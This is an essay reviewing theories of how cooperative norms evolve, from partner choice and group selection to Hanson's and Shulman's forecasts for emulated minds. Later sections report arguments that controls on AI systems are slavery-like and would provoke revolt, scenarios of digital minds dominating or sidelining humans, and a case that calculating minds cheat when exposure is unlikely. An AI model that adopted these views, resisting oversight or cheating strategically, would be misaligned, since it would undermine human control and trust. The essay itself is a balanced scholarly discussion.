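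An even split depends on both people having equally good alternatives. Suppose one of the fishers could catch six fish alone and the other only two, and together they could catch ten. If they split the two extra fish evenly, one takes home seven and the other three, and the weaker fisher has no better offer elsewhere. *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (Debove, André and Baumard, 2015) reports an experiment and simulations in which choosing partners led to equal divisions only when people had equal outside options. So partner choice explains fairness among equals much better than it explains fairness to people who have no good alternative.

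Richerson and colleagues did not answer Baumard's article directly, but they answered a related proposal by Randolph Nesse, who thinks people's choices of social partners shaped human goodness. They argue that if choosing partners were enough, cooperation between non-relatives would be extensive in many species. They add that even simple partnerships, such as marriage and trade, depend on norms in every kind of society, and that norms greatly strengthen the rewards for being a good partner.

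Partner choice also has trouble explaining cooperation on the unpaved lane. A fisher can find another boat, but the ten households can't easily find new neighbours, and a shirker goes on using the gravel that the others put down. Reputation might still help if shirking on the lane lost a household its friends or trading partners, but only if the neighbours already agreed that shirking is a reason to avoid someone, which is itself a norm.

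### Generosity to strangers

In many experiments, people give money anonymously to strangers they will never meet. Supporters of group selection often cite this as evidence that people have internalised cooperative norms. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) offers a simpler explanation. People can rarely be certain that they won't meet a stranger again. Wrongly assuming they won't can lose them the benefits of a long cooperative relationship, which is much worse than being generous once to someone they never see again.

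Suppose that helping a stranger costs 1, and that if the two do meet again, the friendship will be worth 9 after that cost. If p is the chance of meeting again, helping pays on average when

9p > 1 − p

which is whenever p is above 10 percent. Someone who is 85 percent sure that she will never see the stranger again still gains 0.5 on average by helping (0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1). In the researchers' simulations, agents evolved to be generous even when the signs suggested a one-off meeting. An experimenter who promises a participant total anonymity is dealing with a mind that evolved where such promises were rarely true.

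Richerson and colleagues cite a critique by their co-author Matthew Zefferman, who argued that the model assumes cooperating is the best thing to do when people meet repeatedly. But repeated meetings can support many stable patterns, some quite uncooperative, and a person does better by learning the local pattern than by cooperating automatically. If he is right, the value of 9 in the example depends on the norms of the place where the strangers meet.

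In another commentary, the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue more broadly that cooperation in large societies comes from a psychology adapted to small ones. Minds that evolved to trade, form alliances and detect cheats in a small band can also run a stock exchange, as long as each person's role makes sense to them, just as eyes that evolved to see things a few miles away can also see stars. On this view, group selection may not be needed to explain large-scale cooperation. Tooby and Cosmides point out that states that tried to organise production around general benevolence, such as the Soviet Union, performed terribly and relied heavily on threats.

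Tooby and Cosmides also doubt the experiments. In one, people who normally gave a stranger some money stopped giving when they could also take money from the stranger. In another, where bystanders could reward an unfair person as well as punish them, average punishment fell almost to zero. Richerson and colleagues reply that people in the first experiment took only modest amounts, and that very few took anything when both sides had worked for their money. They do not answer the second result in detail, and it is a problem for the view that bystanders generally punish unfairness out of principle.

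Richerson and colleagues also question how small ancestral societies were. Foragers cooperated beyond the family, and tens of thousands of years ago they had trade networks that crossed whole regions. The Turkana number about a million and have no formal leaders, though some people have much more prestige than others. Richerson and colleagues agree that people can't have evolved major new genetic adaptations for giant societies in the past 5,000 years. They think tribal instincts evolved earlier and new institutions then made giant societies possible.

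In another commentary, Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton argue that a universal instinct need not produce similar generosity everywhere, because an evolved mind can respond to local conditions. People may share more in one place than another because sharing benefits them more there, without having learned different norms. To separate these explanations, researchers have to compare groups that live in similar conditions, or follow people who move.

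### Do groups evolve at all?

Some critics object to the idea of group selection itself. Krasnow and Delton borrow an example from the biologist George Williams, who distinguished a herd of fast deer from a fast herd. The herd is fast because fast deer left more offspring, which doesn't require competition between herds. They argue that a group can likewise cooperate well because cooperation benefits its members. They also complain that after 30 years the theory mostly explains things everyone already knew, such as the existence of religion. Richerson and colleagues reply that Darwin's *Origin of Species* also explained known facts. That is fair, but Darwin's theory later made predictions too.

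The psychologist Steven Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, argues that groups don't replicate the way genes do. A gene makes many copies of itself, nearly all exact, and the rare errors occur regardless of whether they would be useful. A successful empire grows or lasts longer instead of producing many similar empires, and people often introduce its new features on purpose. Pinker thinks that calling this natural selection adds nothing to ordinary history. He also stresses that people may fight for a group because others force, pay or deceive them, so a group's success in war is poor evidence that its members evolved to sacrifice themselves.

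Richerson and colleagues don't think that cultural group selection requires exact copying, since Darwin got natural selection right despite a mistaken theory of inheritance. They require that groups differ, and that the differences last and affect which groups succeed. But they concede that only one of their three processes, in which groups grow or die out, is natural selection. In the other two, people decide to imitate a successful neighbour or to move to a better-run group. Richerson and colleagues don't mind if others treat the three as separate processes.

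If villagers adopt a neighbouring village's rule because they see that it would benefit them, supporters of cultural group selection can call this selection by imitation, and Singh and colleagues can call it self-interest. Singh and colleagues accept that the two accounts make the same predictions when power is widely shared or when the interests of the powerful match the group's. Much of the dispute is therefore about labels, though not the part about groups that destroy or absorb each other.

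Another problem is that "success" is ambiguous for a cultural trait. The earlier example of two groups with 80 and 20 cooperators counted a person's successors as "children or imitators", but a person can have many of one and few of the other. A celibate priest may have no children and hundreds of followers. El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, used the Price equation to show that selection on culture favours traits that gain the most learners, whether or not they help people have children. When a trait gains learners but leaves people with fewer children, genes that make people resist it should spread. A norm of self-sacrifice that relies on people being gullible would therefore tend to meet more resistance over time. The usual answer is that punishment removes the conflict between following the norm and having children,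 since someone who breaks an enforced norm may also lose allies and chances to marry.

The philosopher Lewens, in *Cultural selection* (2024), doubts that the Price equation can be applied neatly to culture. The equation requires a clear count of each person's successors, separate from how closely those successors resemble that person. But a young woman may learn honesty from her grandmother, hard bargaining from a market trader and much else from her own reflection. It isn't obvious whose successor she is, or how many successors her grandmother has.

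Lewens largely leaves cultural group selection aside, because he thinks it would need a book of its own. His broader conclusion still bears on it, though: culture can improve without selection, because people reason about what works. He notes that Darwin credited selection between tribes with extending kindness beyond the family, but explained later improvements in moral rules by language, experience and reason instead. Lewens makes a similar point about the Tukanoan people of Amazonia, who have an elaborate method for making poisonous manioc safe to eat. Blind copying could preserve the method, but it can't explain how anyone came up with it.

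The mathematics does not settle the dispute. Some biologists say that group selection is only kin selection described differently, because both depend on whether altruists benefit other altruists often enough. The two calculations agree when each person's contribution has a fixed value. But if a fish trap takes six people to build, five builders get nothing, a sixth makes the trap work, and a seventh adds nothing, so one person's work has no single value. The Price equation still gives an average, but that average changes with the make-up of the groups, so it can describe what happened without explaining it.

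### What would tell the explanations apart

Both accounts allow a norm enforced by punishment to last without competition between groups, so the norm's origin is better evidence than its survival. If groups settle on norms largely by accident, isolated groups should have many useless norms, and useful ones should become common only after groups have competed. If people design their norms, most should be useful to somebody from the start, and it should be possible to identify who.

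Changes in power within a group also help distinguish self-interested enforcement from competition between groups. When young Suri men in East Africa acquired guns and wealth, the institutions their elders had used to keep order weakened, as we would expect if people enforce norms out of self-interest. Something similar happened among the Enga of Papua New Guinea in the 1990s, although Enga leaders later seem to have regained some control, partly through the church. Competition between groups would be the better explanation if rules changed mainly after defeat, after contact with a stronger neighbour, or when members began to leave. The case for it would be stronger still if a rule spread even though it made the powerful people in each group worse off.

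The explanations also have different implications for minds that can be copied, although the critics discussed here were writing about ordinary people. Bargaining works only if each side has interests to defend and something the other side needs. In the hunting example, the duty to share faded once households could feed themselves. An employer who could copy workers at will might have as little reason to bargain as those households had to share, and the worker, like the weaker fisher, might have no better offer.

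Reputation would work among emulated minds only if they had lasting memories and some reason to care about future dealings. Hanson's short-lived spurs would have few future dealings of their own, though they might care about their clan's reputation. If cooperative norms depend on bargaining and reputation, even fierce competition between emulation firms would not replace these. If people instead follow norms out of habits and loyalties learned long ago, copies would keep the norms for as long as the habits lasted.

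## The case that competition would favour cooperative norms among emulated minds

Emulated minds could face far more competition than people do now, so some theorists expect them to keep cooperative norms, or even to recover norms that modern people are losing. Robin Hanson has made the most detailed case for this. In 1994 he argued that cheap copying would make the selection of values powerful again, and in the past few years he has added that human culture badly needs such selection.

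### Why copying would speed up the selection of values

Selection currently has little effect on human values because people reproduce slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families averaged nine children for a century. If all their descendants kept that attitude to family size, they would eventually make up most of the population, but the world economy changes much faster than that.

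Copying would remove this delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two lines of emulations start out equally rich. One reinvests all it can and doubles its wealth every month, which is roughly how fast Hanson thinks the economy might grow. The other spends a little more on things it enjoys, so its wealth grows by 90 percent a month. After a year the thrifty line holds 65 percent of their combined wealth, and after ten years it holds 99.8 percent. A human family line with the same 5 percent advantage in each generation would need about 3,000 years to get that far ahead.

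Hanson expects selection among emulations to favour whatever earns a line of copies the highest long-term return, including the return on training and on any leisure that keeps its members productive. Pleasures that don't help in this way would tend to disappear. He doesn't expect the most eager copiers to win, because those who make copies just for the company would become numerous for a while but hold a shrinking share of total wealth. The winners would also worry less about death, and might regard the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party. Investors would speed this up by seeking out capable people with extreme or pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay a loan.

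Selection for high returns favours honesty only where honesty raises returns, but Hanson thinks it often would. Lenders could refuse to deal with any emulation whose copies had deliberately defaulted, which would give each clan of copies a reason to keep its members honest. In *The Age of Em* he predicts that emulations will be more honest, cooperative and law-abiding than people are today. One reason is that employers would copy the most productive workers, who tend to be agreeable and conscientious. Another is that he expects most emulations to have lived for 50 subjective years or more, and older people lie less and commit fewer crimes.

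These are mostly reasons why lenders and employers would pick trustworthy individuals. They would apply even if no group's norms ever outcompeted another's, so they support Hanson's prediction but don't show that cultural group selection would occur.

### A return to the norms of farmers

Hanson also expects farmers' norms to return among emulations. He divides human history into the eras of foraging, farming and industry. Foragers, in his account, had norms against bragging, violence and hoarding meat. Farming required people to do things that felt unnatural, such as staying in one place, obeying superiors and saving for next year, so farming societies relied on stronger pressure to conform and on religions whose gods cared about morals. Industry then made people rich enough to feel less threatened by these pressures, and they drifted back towards the more relaxed habits of foragers. Emulations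 would earn barely enough to live on, so Hanson expects the pressures to return.

In *Forage vs Farm Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he adds that the farmers' particular rules matter less than their methods of getting people to live in strange new ways. Religion, honour and an ideal of self-sacrifice might help emulations accept, for example, being deleted when a more efficient version of themselves arrives. One reader doubted this, because religious people often accept death less readily than the stereotype suggests.

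Hanson expects emulations to value honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work more than people in rich countries do now, and sharing and consensus less, so farmer-like norms are not simply more cooperative ones. In *Forager, Farmer Morals*, also on Overcoming Bias, he describes forager morality as mostly concerned with conflicts between a person and the group, such as refusing to share, and farmer morality as more concerned with conflicts within a person, such as the temptation to be lazy or buy luxuries. An emulation with farmer morality might be a reliable colleague and still feel little duty to help one who had run out of money.

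The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), disputes the link between poverty and these values, saying income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. Hanson acknowledges that wealth is only one influence on people's values, and much of his case rests on differences between rich and poor countries, which might have other causes. But if Caplan is right about individuals, a fall in wages might not change an emulation's values much. Hanson could still rely on his 1994 argument, which doesn't require anyone's values to change, because the people who already have the right values are the ones who get copied.

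An emulation's poverty also might not feel like a farmer's. Farmers feared hunger and disease, and an emulation on a Malthusian wage need not suffer either. It would still have reason to fear losing its hardware, but if Hanson is right about which values competition would favour, it would fear that less than farmers feared death.

### Cultural drift

More recently Hanson has begun to worry about human culture itself. He distinguishes practices that a person or firm can change alone, such as a tool or an accounting method, from those that only a whole group can change, such as its norms and its ideas about who deserves respect. He thinks the first kind is improving at record speed. Private experiments do much less to improve the second kind, so he concludes, as Boyd and Richerson do about tribal norms, that much of the selection has to come from competition between groups.

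Hanson thinks this works only if there are enough different cultures, selection among them is strong, norms don't change too much for internal reasons, and the environment doesn't change too fast. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, on the blog Nothing Human, quotes his view that modern life has damaged all four conditions. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, and then, at least among the elite, something close to a single world culture. Health, wealth and peace mean that cultures rarely die out. People admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether a society will last. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, meaning change in norms that selection is too weak to correct.

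Hanson admits in *Cultural Network Structure*, on Overcoming Bias, that counting cultures is a crude way to measure variety. He now prefers modularity, roughly how many more ties people have within their own cluster than with other clusters. This fits the earlier models, in which copying outsiders tends to lower F_ST.

Hanson's main evidence of drift is the fall in birth rates. He predicts that population will shrink, innovation will nearly stop, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will replace today's world culture within a few centuries. This forecast is the weakest part of the thesis. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an interview in which Boyd and Richerson doubted that a smaller population would slow innovation much, because universities and other specialised institutions now do much of the work that once depended on large numbers of people. Hanson replies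 that Boyd probably doesn't know the economic research on the subject. Some of his readers point out that the Amish themselves could change a lot in three hundred years.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk Hanson gave in 2024, raises a more basic objection. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection between cultures is working as it should, so it is unclear what has broken. Hanson answered in the comments that people value things about their own culture that its replacement would lose, just as Romans who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. That is a good reason to worry about low birth rates, but it makes strong selection a risky remedy, because selection might remove the values he wants to protect, such as open inquiry.

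### Would digital minds escape it?

Digital minds would get their first norms from human culture, so they could inherit our cultural drift as well. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers emulations and other AI systems together, and the only improvement he is confident of is stronger selection. With wages near subsistence, a badly run group could again fall to poverty, disease or war. A reader asked whether a virtual world couldn't easily prevent these, especially disease. Poverty would be harder to prevent, because hardware and electricity always have to be paid for. But poverty selects between norms only to the extent that minds with different norms belong to different groups, and otherwise selects between individual minds.

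Hanson is unsure whether there would be enough cultural variety among digital minds. Easy communication, specialised work and dense cities would all push them towards a single culture, but the switch to digital life would force every group to change many of its customs, perhaps in different ways. He was more hopeful in *The Age of Em*, where he expected emulations running at different speeds to develop different cultures. He sees no reason for cultural drift within groups to change, since digital minds would probably inherit the human mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for those who campaign for it.

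In this post, Hanson measures the other factors relative to the speed of environmental change, rather than treating that speed as a separate factor. *The Age of Em* suggests that the speed of change might also become more favourable. He expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a month would feel like 83 years. To such a mind, an economy that doubled every month would seem to change less than a quarter as fast as ours does to us.

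The last factor is human control. Hanson thinks people may impose strict controls on digital minds out of hostility and a fear of "misalignment", in which AI systems have goals that conflict with ours. Digital minds under such controls could not form their own cultures, and would drift along with ours until they revolted. He describes this as a neglected downside of AI safety work.

In 2026 he became a little more optimistic. People generally dislike letting the profit motive into marriage or the raising of children, but he suggests in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, that they might let capitalism run much of the lives of AI systems. Market competition could then supply the selection that human culture lacks. He thinks people who love AI systems could prevent this by shielding them from markets, as they shield one another, and people who fear AI systems could prevent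 it by passing laws that tie them to human culture. One Overcoming Bias commenter objected that AI systems would change the products and habits that decide which of them succeed, so markets would not be a fixed test.

### Coalitions, anger and friendship

Another defence of competition, from discussions of a future with many competing AI systems, begins with the origin of human values. It responds to the fear that hard competition would leave minds with no aim except to gain resources and multiply. Living things have competed for scarce resources for billions of years without converging on a single best organism. Even plankton, which drift in water that is much the same everywhere, remain very diverse. One reason is that when a type becomes common, others gain by exploiting its weaknesses, so it loses some of its advantage.

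Competition hasn't made all people ruthless. Several people who band together can usually beat one stronger person, so competition rewards those who can form coalitions. Many human emotions help coalitions deal with members who take without giving. Anger makes people punish cheats even when it would be easier to let the matter go. Friendship keeps people helping each other through bad years. Even envy may be useful, because it makes people resist anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. Rules against stealing and killing save people from working out each time whether they could get away with it.

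If human values arose in this way, other minds under similar pressures should develop similar ones. Many mammals show affection and play, and cooperation has evolved many times. The argument requires even less for emulations, since they would start out with human emotions and rules, and competition would only have to keep these useful. Whether it did so would depend on several conditions that an economy of copies might not meet, such as a rough equality of power.

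This argument does not depend on cultural group selection. Baumard and colleagues could accept most of it, since people who choose their partners also reward loyalty and avoid cheats. But such explanations of anger or friendship are easier to propose than to test, and the same competition also produced slavery and massacres. Defenders of the argument concede that competition does not necessarily produce goodness, and that minds which cooperate with one another might not cooperate with humans. People have mostly cooperated with others of roughly equal power, and their treatment of other animals is a discouraging precedent if humans become the weaker party.

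### What "adaptive" means

Hanson's main claim is that strong selection would make the cultures of digital minds adaptive, but his readers have complained for years that he uses "adaptive" loosely. One Overcoming Bias reader asked for a definition and got a link to several written by a chatbot. Under most of them, a trait is adaptive if it makes the lineage that carries it more common. The reader replied that this doesn't specify whether the lineage is a family or a culture, the same ambiguity as with the celibate priest who has many followers. In a third sense, an AI system is adaptive if it makes a profit for its owner, who then runs more copies of it.

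These meanings would overlap more for emulations. A new copy is both a descendant and another follower of the same norms, and owners would make more copies of whichever emulations earned most. So the ambiguity weakens Hanson's argument about emulations less than it weakens his argument about birth rates.

But no version of "adaptive" means kind, fair or cooperative. One Overcoming Bias commenter pointed out that nuclear weapons are adaptive for the countries that have them but make the world more dangerous for everyone. Another suggested that the values most likely to win might be those that favour one's own group over its rivals. Anyone who thinks everybody's welfare matters equally would then have a reason to want less cultural competition. Hanson admits in *The Age of Em* that adaptive behaviour could leave life as a whole worse off.

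Hanson's best answer is in another Overcoming Bias discussion, where he writes that "without adaptive behavior, your lineage soon ceases to exist", so people with any long-term goal need to be adaptive. He is right that a culture that dies out can't protect anything. But a culture can survive by giving up what its members cared about, and Hanson himself expects emulations to lose most of the pleasures that don't cover their economic cost.

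### Why others want to control digital minds

Hanson thinks digital minds should be as free to change their culture as each human generation is. In another Overcoming Bias post, he says that keeping them servile looks a lot like slavery, and that he finds it inexplicable that some people expect free digital minds to exterminate humanity. His readers replied that he predicts the new cultures will quickly dominate the world, and that a culture very good at spreading may not leave land and energy to people too weak to defend them.

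Another reader thought it would matter a great deal which minds people create. Someone might build a mind that wants only to clean houses, and its descendants might inherit the future. The reader wrote that a prehistoric hunter-gatherer would be baffled by the modern world but would recognise families, love and beauty. A world of spotless, empty houses would contain nothing the hunter-gatherer cared about. This worry applies less to emulations, who would begin as people, but selection could still change them greatly.

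Another fear is that institutions could gradually stop serving biological humans, even without hostility or intent. Governments and businesses serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent, and this reason would weaken if digital minds supplied most of these. Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on their investments, as retired people do now, because powerful emulations would rely on the same laws that protect human property to keep the peace among themselves. He also warned in 1994 that treating uploads as property would make a revolt more likely, since violence is more common between groups that live apart.

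Caplan thinks humans would have more power than that. He argues that they would do little of the work but would be enormously rich and ultimately in charge. If so, their spending and investment would help decide which emulations got copied. Humans could then influence the norms of emulated minds through the same markets that Hanson hopes will free those norms.

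## The case that copying minds removes what made competition benign

Human groups have had an incentive, though often a weak one, to keep norms their members could tolerate, because people could leave, shirk or revolt and were hard to replace. An employer who can copy a willing worker has much less of that incentive. Some writers therefore expect competition among emulated minds to be harsher than among human groups, even if it produces more cooperation.

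### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of emulated minds whose members would each accept deletion for the group's aims. Much of their advantage would come from their efficiency.

People work better at some hours than at others, and not at all while asleep. A firm could save an emulation at her best moment, start a copy from that saved state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she produces 10 units in her best hour but averages 6 an hour over an eight-hour working day. Running continuously, she produces 48 units a day. Twenty-four fresh copies, run one after another for an hour each on the same hardware, would produce 240. Shulman thinks the gain could be severalfold for tasks that take less than about an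 hour. For longer jobs, the firm could let one emulation learn the material, then divide the work among copies of her saved at that point.

In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes a variant in which one emulation is on permanent holiday. Each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of holidays and starts work cheerful, yet 99.9 percent of the firm's emulations are working at any moment. A copy would try to escape if she cared mainly about her own survival, but not if she were a member of a superorganism.

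Superorganisms could also train their members better. A group could teach a million copies of one emulation by different methods, copy the best performers for the next round, and delete the others. It could alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Some improvements would work only on copies of the emulation used in the experiments, so lineages that experimented on themselves would gain a further advantage. To pay for the experiments, the group would have to keep its improved workers scarce enough to earn more than subsistence wages. Software companies limit copying through copyright, but a superorganism could trust its members not to copy themselves too often.

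The group could test copies' loyalty by putting them through staged situations and observing their software directly, then save a version that proved trustworthy. To keep copies from diverging, members would agree to deletion after a short time, and fresh copies would replace them. The group would then have any number of workers with the same motives, who could act together without laws or contracts.

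Some people might already be willing to die so that a fellow copy can carry on. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. Dying for a fellow copy is not quite the same, but someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might accept it. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for her country. Even a selfish emulation would have a reason to make her copies selfless, because if she cares equally about the two people she is about to become, she will want each to care about the other.

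Wages near subsistence would make even a small advantage decisive. If hardware for one emulation rents for $10 a day and an ordinary emulation earns just over that, a superorganism whose members each earn $12 can bid the rent up to $11. The ordinary emulation can then no longer pay for the hardware it needs to exist. A human worker who falls behind a rival by the same margin usually just earns less.

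Shulman expects competition between countries to undermine any ban on superorganisms. If a country that allows them doubles its economy every month and a country that bans them doubles its economy every two months, then after a year the first economy has grown 4,096-fold and the second 64-fold. The second country would have to drop its ban or risk domination by the first.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight, in an extreme form of parochial altruism. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy a rival, but whose retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacking side. Self-interested individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism could treat the loss as ordinary deletion and replace its dead on new hardware built with the spoils.

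Shulman argues that identical, loyal copies could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, with perhaps one watcher for every resident. A government staffed this way could protect a liberal constitution or run a permanent dictatorship. Superorganisms could also enforce treaties with one another, for example through joint inspection teams, and so might form a single world authority. That would increase the risk of a world authority with terrible values, but reduce the risk that unrestrained competition would erode human values. Shulman suggests choosing and raising the first emulations carefully, so that whatever authority emerges keeps more of what humans care about.

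A superorganism would cooperate almost perfectly and have little use for norms, because its members would have few interests that conflicted with the group's. The neighbours on the unpaved lane needed snubs because each household had interests of its own.

### What shared values would cost

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that shared values are harder to maintain than Shulman assumes. Successful organisms and organisations tend to enforce them strictly on a small scale and loosely on a large one. The parts of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change. Finding and correcting every difference could take more effort than the unity is worth.

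Frequent resets would keep copies' values the same, but would also throw away what the copies had learned. Suppose one member of a clan spends a year advising shipping companies and another spends it advising hospitals. There may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both sets of skills. If the clan keeps a single template that is fairly good at both jobs, rivals with specialists will beat it at each. Hanson noted in a comment on Econlib that workers in many jobs keep learning about customers, tools and suppliers.

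Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land could not feed them, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, without anyone sacrificing himself for a common cause. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Clans would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights inside a clan would take little extra effort.

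In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson predicts that emulation firms and cities would be wary of relying too heavily on any one copy-clan. Farming societies depended heavily on extended families, whose members had strong reasons to help one another. He argues that industrial societies had to weaken these families, giving up some cooperation, because industry needed people who would move, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. A firm that hired most of its workers from one copy-clan could have worse nepotism than family firms do, because clan members would favour one another and end up in jobs that didn't suit them.

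Hanson concedes that copies of one intensively trained emulation might do all the work in some range of jobs and would find it a little easier to cooperate, but he sees no reason for such groups to grow until they span the world. This is a good reply about size, since Shulman doesn't show that the benefits of shared values keep rising as a group grows. It is less convincing about deletion, because Hanson's own contracts also end in deletion, and a firm wary of nepotism could still hire workers from many different clans who accept it. No human family could copy its best worker, so the decline of family clans is weak evidence of how firms would treat a clan several times as productive as its rivals.

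### The workers an employer would choose

Bryan Caplan's main objection, which does not depend on clans, is that Hanson often predicts what emulations would do from what people typically do, even though employers would copy only a hand-picked few. In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain and have hardly any personal life. He later wrote on Econlib that the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory can answer that question.

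Caplan also expects employers to rule by fear. Bosses today rarely threaten workers with pain, because the workers would quit. Slaves could not quit, yet their owners often offered rewards as well as punishments. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), Caplan explains this by owners not knowing how much each slave could do. Such an owner will set some quotas too high and punish people already doing their best. If he threatens to execute everyone who produces less than the top tenth, he has to kill nine tenths of his workforce.

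Copying would let an employer of emulations find out what each worker could do. In an Econlib post of July 2016, Caplan describes running a few dozen copies of a worker, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel and recording what they achieve. The employer could then demand the same from every other copy and threaten to torture those who fell short. Harsh punishment had been wasteful because owners did not know what their workers could do.

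Hanson replies that most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was strong, and that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was unproductive. Threats of pain, he says, seem to help only with the most routine physical work. He thinks the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who work hard for reasons other than fear of pain. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he says docile workers aren't especially productive today. Caplan answers that research on motivation deals with workers who are free to quit, and that the labour camps existed mainly to crush enemies. He cites the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution and built a bomb quickly. One example can't settle the matter, and those scientists may also have worked for rewards or for their country.

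Hanson is probably right that fear is a poor motive for work that needs initiative. But the two parts of Caplan's argument are independent. If employers copy only people who never complain, they don't need torture, and the workers still can't hold them to any norm. People usually enforce norms by objecting, leaving or withholding help, so an employer who selects against people who do these things also selects against the people who enforce norms.

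The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also raises the possibility that digital workers would be much like slaves and that employers would choose those who liked it. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, one participant thought it far-fetched that employers would seek people willing to give them everything, since workers near subsistence have almost nothing to give. Another replied that some people would agree to be copied with little assurance about what happened to the copy, because they wouldn't identify with it. Emulations facing starvation might likewise agree to experiments on their own minds.

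### What competition could strip out

According to Shulman's summary, Bostrom also warned in 2004 that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely eliminate their happiness, humour and conscious experience.

Suppose that the part of an emulated brain that produces daydreams takes up 3 percent of the hardware. With wages near subsistence, a version without that part could outbid the original, unless daydreaming earned enough to cover its hardware. The same would apply to jokes, music and rest. Emulations might also buy more and more of their thinking from outside, which would make individuals less distinct. If consciousness weren't the most effective way to earn wages, it might disappear too. According to *Superintelligence 18*, the result could be an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it.

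*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes a trap that can catch any set of competitors. One of them finds a way to compete better by sacrificing something they all value. The others must do the same or be outcompeted, so eventually they all lose it. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold this back, but Alexander expects technology to weaken all three. Copying would certainly weaken the physical limits. An employer of humans has to let them sleep, but an employer of emulations could restart a rested copy.

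Alexander's review of *The Age of Em* predicts that employers would drug and alter emulations until they never had a thought unrelated to their work. He saw little difference between that and an economy without people. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that many apparent distractions are useful. Breaks make even motivated people more productive, and people whose minds wander can notice problems they would miss when focused. Workers who build good relationships often do better than those who only complete tasks, and love and sex can help form those relationships. Hanson also pointed out that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who wrote long essays in his spare time, was the sort of person an emulation economy would copy.

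This is a good answer for the early years, which is all Hanson claims. But natural selection shaped these habits in bodies that nobody could edit, so their usefulness today doesn't show that they are the most efficient way to get the same result. One reader of Hanson's post argued that a company would choose any emulation that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power. A small improvement to one mind could let its copies take over an industry, so researchers would have a strong incentive to look for others.

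*Moloch and multi-level selection* lists two other replies to Alexander's essay: real markets are never perfectly competitive, and conditions change too much for any one strategy to stay the best. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish, and his conclusion changes if they are only 95 percent selfish. These replies help to explain why human life isn't as grim as his argument might suggest. They are weaker for emulations, because quick copying would bring the labour market closer to perfect competition. Copying could also make the population more selfish, if the remaining 5 percent of generosity made a worker more expensive to employ.

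### Cooperation without concern for others

Even if competing minds cooperated, they might not care about one another. Critics have raised this objection to the argument, described earlier, that competition gave people useful emotions such as friendship and loyalty. People drop many habits once they stop working. A child learns to ask her parents for a lift, and stops asking when she can drive. Friends matter to each other for their own sake, but a mind that cooperates only because cooperation gets results will betray its partners when betrayal gets better results.

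People don't usually work out whether each betrayal would benefit them, partly because they would often get the answer wrong. Suppose that cheating a partner brings in 50, and that exposure would end a partnership worth 900. Cheating is profitable on average only if the chance of exposure is below about 5.6 percent (50/900). Someone who thinks the chance is 3 percent when it is 20 loses 130 on average by cheating. People who can't tell these risks apart do better with a firm rule against cheating, and better still if breaking it would make them feel guilty. A mind that could estimate the risk accurately would follow the rule most of the time, but cheat when the chance of exposure was 3 percent and gain 23 on average.

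Defenders of competition accept that very capable minds might never need firm rules and might keep calculating when to cheat. These minds might always conclude that honesty serves them better, and their society would then look much like ours. But critics point out that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, and a world of only corporations would not be worth much. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would tend to favour selfish AI agents over altruistic ones.

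Emulations would start with human feelings, so competition would have to remove friendship, not just fail to create it. Baumard and colleagues expect calculating cheats to make mistakes, which gives some reason to think that friendship would last. That reason would weaken if an emulation could make a fast copy and have it spend a subjective month working out whether a particular fraud would succeed.

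Competition causes some losses that every competitor would like to avoid. Both sides in an arms race would rather have smaller arsenals, so both benefit from a treaty that they can enforce. Other losses arise because competitors want different things, and a treaty doesn't help with those. A clan that wanted only more copies of itself would have an advantage over kind minds, even if they competed just as hard and planned to use their winnings differently. It could use up resources that everyone else was saving for something better, and it would grow faster, like the thriftier of the two lines of emulations described earlier. Refusing to lie, or protecting fragile biological humans, would put kind minds at a further disadvantage.

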